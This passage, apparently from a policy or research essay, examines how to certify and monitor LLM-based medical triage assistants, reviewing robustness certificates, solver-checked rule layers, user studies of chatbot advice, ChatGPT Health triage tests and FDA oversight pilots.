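Huang and colleagues also report that their method enlarges the typical certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. The size of a region is the number of possible texts within the radius, and each word added to the radius multiplies that number enormously. On a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles, the region grew by 29 orders of magnitude when the average radius rose from 4.9 to 10.7 words.

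*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a commercial model, ChatGPT-3.5, by sending it queries. The system first keeps only the words that a language model ranks as important. It then swaps some of these for synonyms to make 1,000 versions of each text, discards versions whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote. The average radius was 1.6 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.5 for news items and 1.2 for school mathematics problems.

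These figures are less certain than the word "certified" suggests. The formula contains a factor between 0 and 1 for how often the model's answer changes when a run includes an altered word. Setting this factor to 1 would always be safe but would shrink the radius. Wang and colleagues instead estimate it from the unaltered text, assuming that whether a run includes an altered word is roughly independent of the model's answer. That assumption is weakest under a deliberate attack, when the certificate matters most, because an attacker would choose the words on which the answer depends.

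### Text and images together

A mother might send the triage assistant a photograph of small red spots with the message "she has a fever and is very sleepy". Many rashes and fevers are harmless, but together these signs could mean meningitis. An attacker could alter both the photograph and the text. Separate certificates for each would not cover this attack, because two alterations that are each too small to change the answer alone may change it together.

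*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a certificate that covers changes to an image and its accompanying text together. The system adds noise to the image while replacing words in the text, and a formula gives the largest safe image change, called the image radius, for each number of changed text fragments. The method was tested on a filter for offensive content, using 400 memes whose picture and caption were each acceptable alone but not together. For the 100 memes that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 when the text could also change, against 3.99 when only the image could change.

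The text guarantee was weaker. It covered about three fragments added at the end of the caption, but on average only a third of a fragment if the attacker could change any part of the caption. Certifying each meme took about 500 seconds on a powerful processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes, and either wait would be too long for a patient with chest pain.

The image radii are large partly because the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It blocks a meme if the estimated probability of "unsafe" is above 0.0046%, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. With noise of 1, a meme with half of its noisy copies classified as unsafe has an image radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under majority voting. A triage assistant could similarly send a patient to hospital if even a small share of runs recommended it. That advice would be very hard to overturn, but the assistant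 would also send many more healthy people to hospital. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the classifier less useful on unaltered inputs.

### What the radius leaves out

Smoothing assumes that a small change to the input should not alter the answer. This is mostly reasonable for medical images, since a quarter of a brightness step has no clinical meaning, but it is often wrong for patients' messages.

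| Change to the message | Words changed | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no chest pain" becomes "I have chest pain" | One | Yes |
| "It started two years ago" becomes "It started two hours ago" | One | Yes |
| "Chest pain" becomes "chset pain" | One | No |
| The patient writes in Swahili instead of English | All | No |

Suppose the assistant tells someone who writes "I have no chest pain" to stay at home, and a certifier proves that no one-word change to the message would alter this advice. The assistant would then also tell someone who writes "I have chest pain" to stay at home. The certificate has proved a dangerous fault, and a larger radius would be worse because the same advice would hold for even more messages.

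At the other extreme, a translation changes too much of the text to fall within any plausible radius. A certificate for an English message therefore does not show how the system would respond to the same message in Swahili. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem when they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

Certifying only against synonym swaps avoids some of this problem, because deleting "no" is not a synonym swap. But it requires a list of synonyms, and ordinary lists are unreliable in medicine. In British English, "fit" can mean "healthy" or "seizure", so replacing it with "healthy" could be harmless in one message and hide an emergency in another.

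Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a condition closer to what medicine needs. Many systems convert a question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, to find relevant documents. The condition holds when edits that change a text's meaning move its embedding further than edits that don't. On general-knowledge texts, it held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but for only 20% to 30% of short questions designed to be difficult, and patients tend to write short messages.

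A weaker guarantee may be enough for accidental changes. Zhou and colleagues offer certificates against random changes, such as typing errors and odd formatting, that don't require thousands of runs for each message. These certificates cover likely changes rather than the worst case, so they suit a patient who mistypes because of numb fingers but not a deliberate attack.

### Proving the rules around the model

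A maker can also have fixed rules make the decision instead of the model. In such a version of the triage assistant, the model would read the message and fill in a form with 20 entries, such as "chest pressure: yes, no or unknown". The rules would then choose the advice. The form can be completed in about 3.5 billion ways, and a computer can prove properties of the rules' advice that hold for all of them.

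A program called a solver can check a safety requirement against every possible patient form without trying them one by one. It receives the rules and the opposite of the requirement, for example "chest pressure is yes and the advice is to stay at home", and searches for a form that satisfies both. If none exists, the requirement holds for every possible form. If one exists, the solver displays it, so the maker can see which patient the rules would fail.

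*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* tests this on three published guidelines. One concerns babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. The 53 possible ages and five findings, each normal or abnormal, give 53 × 32 = 1,696 combinations. The solver proved that the rules never send home a baby whom the guideline would keep in hospital. When the researchers left out one blood count to imitate a programming error, the solver found that the rules would discharge a 22-day-old with an abnormal count. In a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, writing "and" instead of "or" between two limits would leave some women untreated, and the solver found an example.

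The paper also compares the solver with other ways of finding errors. Of 832 small sets of rules, 612 contained a safety violation.

| Method | Violations found | Average time per set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 of 612 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, reading the rules | 612 of 612 | 5.9 seconds |
| 1,000 random test inputs | 569 of 612 | 0.004 seconds |
| Three physicians, by majority, on a smaller set | 16 of 20 | Not reported |

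GPT-5.5 was as good as the solver at finding errors. The solver's advantage is that when it finds no errors, that proves there are none, whereas a language model may have missed some. Random testing missed errors that appear only when many conditions coincide or after a particular series of visits.

One requirement in the study that would suit the triage assistant well is that changing an important entry to "unknown" must never make the advice less urgent. A maker could prove this for all 3.5 billion forms, and a model could then safely enter "unknown" when a patient's meaning was unclear.

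Rules also partly solve the problem of faithfulness. If the assistant writes "you have chest pressure, so rule 12 sends you to hospital", the explanation is faithful because rule 12 determined the advice. The same rules can serve every language, and a hostile message can't override their result.

The paper states that its proofs do not show that the safety requirements are medically right or that the rules in the proof match the software in use, and that they do not cover anything outside those rules. Most of its sets of rules are artificial, and the researchers did not test a system in clinical use. The solver's software can also be wrong. During the study, the researchers found and fixed an error that had briefly made it report "safe" when it had only run out of time.

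### Checking actions and claims

Some assistants also take actions, such as booking an appointment or changing a prescription. Koomullil would let the model propose an action but have a small, separately checked program allow or block it. Each action has preconditions. For a repeat prescription, these might be a recorded allergy check and a dose below a limit. The proof establishes that no action goes ahead unless its preconditions hold.

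How much this helps depends on who wrote the preconditions. In a trial on computer files, the program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the tester had planted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands and a target of 95%. The program let the other third through because they broke no stated precondition. A maker can use the log to add the missing preconditions one by one, but no proof will establish that the list of preconditions is complete.

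More broadly, Koomullil proposes attaching to each answer a *proof-carrying certificate* that anyone can recheck with a proof-checking program. The certificates concern calculations around the model. In one example, a system recommends a drug and reports 95% support from its documents, although the drug's label directly contradicts the system's claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough. A certificate can prove that the contradicted share of an answer's claims is below a set limit, and the system withholds the answer if it isn't. On general-knowledge questions, this check caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers.

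Koomullil doesn't attempt to certify that a diagnosis is correct, because this would require a formal description of the world. The narrower certificates still assume that a model has correctly split the answer into claims and judged which ones the documents support. The proposal has not been tested in a clinical trial. It also allows the system to drop the claims that fail and send the rest. This could be risky in medicine because, without a rule that keeps related claims together, the system might drop "not if you have kidney disease" and keep the dose.

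### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

The UpDoc insulin product shows how a company can divide the work. FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. According to the FDA decision summary, adults with type 2 diabetes use a mobile app to record their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and medication, by typing or in a spoken or written conversation. The app then gives them instructions from their treatment plan.

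The conversation doesn't determine the dose. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, clinicians set the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety protocols, and the software calculates the insulin instructions from those settings. Innolitics elsewhere describes the dosing algorithms as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

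The language model's role is less well documented. The FDA's description refers to voice and text interactions. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reported the company's June 2026 announcement that the product includes language models that talk to patients. A patent that Innolitics cites describes a language model that fills in set values during a conversation and leaves the dose to a clinical algorithm.

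A maker could prove, for example, that such an algorithm never raises a dose after a low glucose reading or exceeds the clinician's maximum. Insulin adjustment suits this approach because it concerns one disease, one kind of drug and a few numbers. Triage covers far more, but the approach may still work there, since call handlers on England's NHS 111 telephone line already follow a computerised protocol. The difficulty is that some patients' problems match no entry on the form. The rules would need to include a cautious answer for these patients, and if the assistant gave it often, it would send too many people to hospital.

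### From the patient's words to the form

In all these designs, the model still turns the patient's words into inputs for the rules. Suppose a patient says that her glucose is "one-oh-eight" and the model records 180. The algorithm then correctly calculates a dose for 180, which is the wrong dose for her. Similarly, a man who says an elephant is sitting on his chest is describing chest pressure, but if the model enters "no" for that symptom, the system may advise him to stay home without violating any proven requirement. Persuasion can't change the rules, but an attacker can still try to make the model enter the wrong inputs.

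Small error rates add up across a form. If the model gets each of 20 entries right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one patient in 50 will have at least one wrong entry. Many of these errors won't affect the advice, but a proof about the rules can't show how many will.

The maker can reduce the model's role further. UpDoc's app can take glucose readings directly from a connected meter, so those numbers don't have to pass through a conversation. An assistant can also read the form back ("You have no pressure in your chest. Is that right?") and show the final advice in fixed wording so the model can't soften it.

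The maker has to test the remaining entries instead, and report separate results for each language and for misleading messages. These tests are easier to grade than tests of open-ended advice, because a clinician can compare each entry with what the patient wrote. But to claim a miss rate below one in 1,000, the maker still needs thousands of messages for each symptom on the form.

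## Does a certificate still hold once people use the system and the model changes?

No proof or calibrated threshold covers what a patient leaves out of her message or what she does after reading the reply. Every certificate also describes the software as it was when it was tested.

### Three models and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted an LLM, while a control group used whatever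 they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

The models did very well when they received the whole scenario, but the people who used them did not.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Names one while talking to a participant | Participant names one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
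| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. There was further loss after the model answered. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate than these suggestions, so people were poor at picking out the correct ones.

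The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups did about equally badly at choosing a course of action, getting it right in 43% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56%. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

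The usual tests would not have predicted any of this. On exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% where its users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than people did. *MedPRESS* and *SycoEval-EM* also relied on simulated patients, so their failure rates may not hold for real patients.

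*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after somebody has already turned the patient's problem into a clear description. Doctors do that work when they take a history. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 of 80 new patients.

The participants weren't ill, and real fear might make people more or less careful. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. The tests of newer models described next involved no users, so they don't settle the question.

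### Testing a consumer chatbot's triage

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that, among other things, advises people how urgently to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and entered each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

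That well-known figure rests on only four case descriptions of two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 other responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the product never under-triaged. In the asthma case, its explanation mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then explained it away. A grader who checked only whether the explanation mentioned warning signs would have given it credit.

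Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared for only four. One described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of his message, but in none when the message also included normal blood results.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the 60 descriptions, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not ChatGPT Health itself. The original test had required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. The new study varied both the wording of the message and the form of the answer. On the four emergencies, the results depended heavily on the form of the answer.

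| Message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

All the free-text failures recommended same-day care, which the LLM judges had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours", the closest option on the scale. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check went badly. Whether that is a miss depends on whether the patient does the check. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on a differently worded asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

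A certifier should therefore test the sentence patients will read, and decide beforehand how to count advice such as "see a doctor today, and call an ambulance if it gets worse".

Newer models are not reliably better at triage. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in accuracy with newer models. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, but the lowest of these rates is 80 times the one in 1,000 that the maker of the triage assistant wants to claim.

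### When does a human reviewer count as a safeguard?

A maker could respond to these results by putting a clinician between the model and the patient. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials that gave some physicians access to GPT-4. Access did not automatically improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with using conventional resources, though in a related trial it improved their decisions about what to do next. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with an LLM diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the LLM alone. Radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system showed a similar pattern.

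Doctors in such trials often fail to use good advice. A certifier has more reason to worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, because it lets bad advice through. Both faults enter into a simple calculation. Let *e* be the assistant's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

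final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose a nurse corrects half of the assistant's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers.

| Assistant's error rate | Error rate after the nurse's review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% |

The same nurse nearly halves the errors of a poor assistant, has no effect on those of a fair one, and more than doubles those of a good one. In practice, *c* may also fall as the assistant improves, since a nurse who has approved 900 correct answers in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

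A partial remedy in triage is to allow the nurse only to make the advice more urgent. Her mistaken changes then send some healthy people to hospital but can't cause a missed emergency. She still has to notice the assistant's misses, and requiring her to review every answer doesn't show how often she will. The maker can measure this by planting wrong answers among the real ones and stopping them before they reach a patient. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a group of nurses caught all 59 planted errors, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that they catch more than 95% of errors like those.

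### How a certified product changes

After a certifier tests the assistant, its users and its nurses together and signs the certificate, the result can go out of date in three ways.

The maker may change its own part of the system, for example by rewriting the hidden instructions so that the assistant sounds less alarming. The supplier of the foundation model may replace the model. Even if the software stays the same, the world may change: a new virus may spread, a popular new drug may have unfamiliar side effects, or a guideline may lower the threshold for a scan.

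The supplier's changes are the hardest for the maker to control. According to Patil and colleagues, vendors of commercial models don't disclose the exact weights or training data and sometimes don't give a precise version number. They advise researchers to record the vendor's version name and the dates of use, and to keep a set of representative outputs. A maker should do at least this much. The maker can also pay for access to a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

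For planned changes, American law lets the maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would allow release. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The plan for the triage assistant might allow a newer foundation model only if the updated assistant handles 2,995 fresh emergencies without a miss, and require the old model to stay in service otherwise. The findings of Kopka and colleagues are a good reason to insist on such a test.

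A plan covers only changes that the maker foresees and carries out, not those the maker never hears of. Lenz points to the same weakness in the FDA's quality rules. Under those rules, a change to the design triggers new verification after release, but a drift in the assistant's performance without such a change does not.

### How late each monitor notices

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA's discussion paper outlines three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark at intervals against preset thresholds, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model's components.

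Suppose 1,000 people use the triage assistant each day and 20 of them have an emergency. The supplier then updates the model, and the share of emergencies it misses rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Every five days, on average, the assistant now tells one patient with an emergency to stay at home.

| Monitor | Sign of the fault | Average or longest delay | Patients wrongly kept at home by then |
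|---|---|---|---|
| The maker repeats 3,000 test emergencies every three months | About 30 misses instead of three | Up to three months | Up to 18 |
| Clinicians read 200 random conversations a week | A missed emergency appears in the sample | 25 weeks on average | About 35 |
| An alarm watches the share of users sent to hospital | None: the total falls by about one patient every five or six days | No limit | No limit |

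The sampled review is slow to find misses because 200 conversations contain only about four emergencies, and at the new rate the system misses one in every 100 emergencies. Reviewers can also judge only what the patient typed, so if she never mentioned her jaw, the advice to rest may look reasonable.

Repeating the benchmark more often takes little work, because the right answer to every stored emergency is "go now" and a program can do the grading. If the maker ran 300 emergencies every night, all of which the old model had handled correctly, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one new failure on the first night. But the stored cases stay the same while patients change. And if a guideline changes and nobody corrects the answer key, the assistant will keep passing with outdated advice.

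The drift alarm detects large changes well, even though it looks useless in the table. If the share of users sent to hospital fell from 5% to 3%, the daily count would drop from about 50 to 30, which would be obvious within a day or two. The alarm can also detect a sudden rise in messages about children, or a symptom that nobody mentioned last month. It can't show whether the advice is right, so a person has to investigate each alarm.

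None of the three includes finding out what happened to the patients. A nurse could phone people the day after the assistant told them to stay at home, or the maker could match its records with those of local hospitals. If every patient were followed up, the maker would learn of the first miss after 100 emergencies on average, or about five days, plus the time it takes to reach the patient. Privacy law and the cost of the calls make follow-up hard, but it speeds up detection far more than reading extra conversations would.

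### Less certainty before release, more checking after

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

The main argument for this is that testing before release can't find everything, not least because the model in use a year later may not be the one the testers examined. Delay also has drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. A patient who can't get a regulated assistant may well ask an unregulated chatbot instead.

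But patients bear the extra uncertainty. The University Network's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn* reports on a 2026 commentary in *Science*, "AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?", by researchers at Flinders University in Australia. They accept that reasoning models match or surpass doctors on written cases. But they argue that accuracy on such cases doesn't make a system safe, that algorithms deployed without enough safeguards have worsened care, and that AI should work under supervision comparable to what doctors receive. They want success measured by improvements in patients' outcomes.

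That demand partly supports the other side, because nobody can measure outcomes until patients use the product. Researchers can measure the first outcomes in a supervised trial, though it will be too small to find rare failures. But some serious failures can be found before release. Bean and colleagues found one using written scenarios and volunteers, at no risk to any patient. They paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. A regulator could require a study like that of every patient-facing chatbot before considering any trade.

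The proposed monitoring may also be hard to put into practice. FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about whether a device works, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also notes that the monitoring may need new legal powers. The agency would need to be able to stop sales quickly, because monitoring alone would only record the harm.

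The trade seems reasonable for errors that are common, easy to see and easy to correct, such as confusing wording or unnecessary clinic visits. Missed emergencies are rare and often irreversible, and a patient who dies at home can't report the error. If the FDA did accept uncertainty about them, it could limit how many people may use the product until the maker has followed up enough emergencies. At 20 emergencies a day, collecting the 2,995 needed to support a claim of one miss in 1,000 would take five months. Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

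### Confidential files from model developers

The discussion paper also raises the idea of *foundation model device master files*. The FDA already accepts master files from companies that supply parts or materials to device makers. The supplier sends confidential information directly to the agency and lets a device maker refer to it, so FDA reviewers can read the information without the device maker seeing it.

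A file on a foundation model might describe its training data, safety tests and version history. The maker of the triage assistant can't provide this information about the model it rents, so the file would fill a gap in any certificate for the assistant. It would also spare the model's supplier from answering the same questions for each customer.

The file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The maker would therefore remain responsible for a component whose description neither it nor a hospital buying the assistant would be allowed to read. The file would help with silent updates only if the supplier had to revise it and warn customers before changing the model. A supplier whose customers are mostly outside medicine might not want that duty.

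### What the FDA's pilot permits

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms of a programme that has taken applications since January 2026 and covers digital health devices, including those that use generative AI.

The FDA may agree not to enforce certain requirements against a participating company. These can include authorisation before sale, the rules for investigational devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the company collects data on how the device performs in use. The FDA expects the company to use those data when it later applies for ordinary authorisation. It also suggests interim reports on harmful events and new risks, for example every six months.

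The exemption is narrow and applies only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for managing chronic conditions. The company must be based in the United States. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. It may serve only people with listed conditions in four groups: early heart, kidney and metabolic problems such as high blood pressure; more advanced ones such as diabetes; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies for each group. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, providers must also obtain enhanced consent from patients when using a pilot device.

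FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* announced the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom as the first participant in July 2026. It warns that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for their intended uses. A company that advertised itself as "chosen by the FDA" would only have been given permission to collect evidence.

By August there were four participants, according to MedTech Dive. One of them, Limbic, offers people with anxiety or depression a course of phone therapy with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. SonderMind's app for the same conditions excludes people who are suicidal. This exclusion works only if someone notices when a patient becomes suicidal during treatment, and the erratic crisis banner in ChatGPT Health shows that software can't be assumed to detect this. ChatGPT Health is a different product, so its failures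 aren't evidence against either company, but they are a good reason to test whether both companies' products detect when a patient becomes suicidal.

The triage assistant would not qualify, because it deals with sudden illness, no clinician supervises it, and its mistakes can kill. The pilot therefore tests the trade mainly where errors do less harm. That is the right place to start, but it does not settle how the trade would work for triage.

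### Five Swahili speakers a day

Limbic's service in the pilot accepts only English speakers, so it will produce no data on other languages. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists use in languages other than English as a subject for future work on consumer tools like ChatGPT Health.

Monitoring also works worst in the languages that were tested least beforehand. Suppose five of the 1,000 people who use the triage assistant each day write in Swahili. About 36 emergencies a year will come from these users. If the assistant misses one in 20, it will miss fewer than two a year, too few to distinguish from bad luck. Collecting the 299 emergencies needed to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100 would take about eight years, and the maker will have replaced the model several times by then.

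The ordinary monitors would pick up little about these users. A random sample of 200 conversations a week would include one in Swahili. If the assistant normally sends 5% of users to hospital and stopped sending any Swahili speakers, an alarm for Swahili alone would need about 12 days of messages to detect the change with reasonable confidence. An alarm that combined all the languages would never go off. Some failures would also be missing from the figures, because a woman who gets a confusing reply in Swahili may give up or try again in English.

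Repeating the benchmark is the exception, because its statistical power depends on the number of test cases, not the number of users. The nightly test needs only 300 emergency cases in Swahili, but Swahili-speaking patients must have written them and local clinicians must have set the answers. It is also the best defence against a supplier's update that improves the model in English but makes it worse in Swahili.

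With only thirty-five Swahili conversations a week, a clinician could read all of them in about three hours and phone everyone whom the assistant told to stay at home. Swahili speakers would then be monitored more closely than English speakers are. Finding that clinician is difficult, and a second is needed to check the first one's judgement, since researchers have yet to show that LLM judges grade Swahili reliably. Several makers could share a small panel of reviewers and pool their anonymised misses, which would also shorten the eight years. A maker that can't find even one qualified reviewer shouldn't offer Swahili, because it would probably learn of a failure only from a newspaper or a lawsuit.
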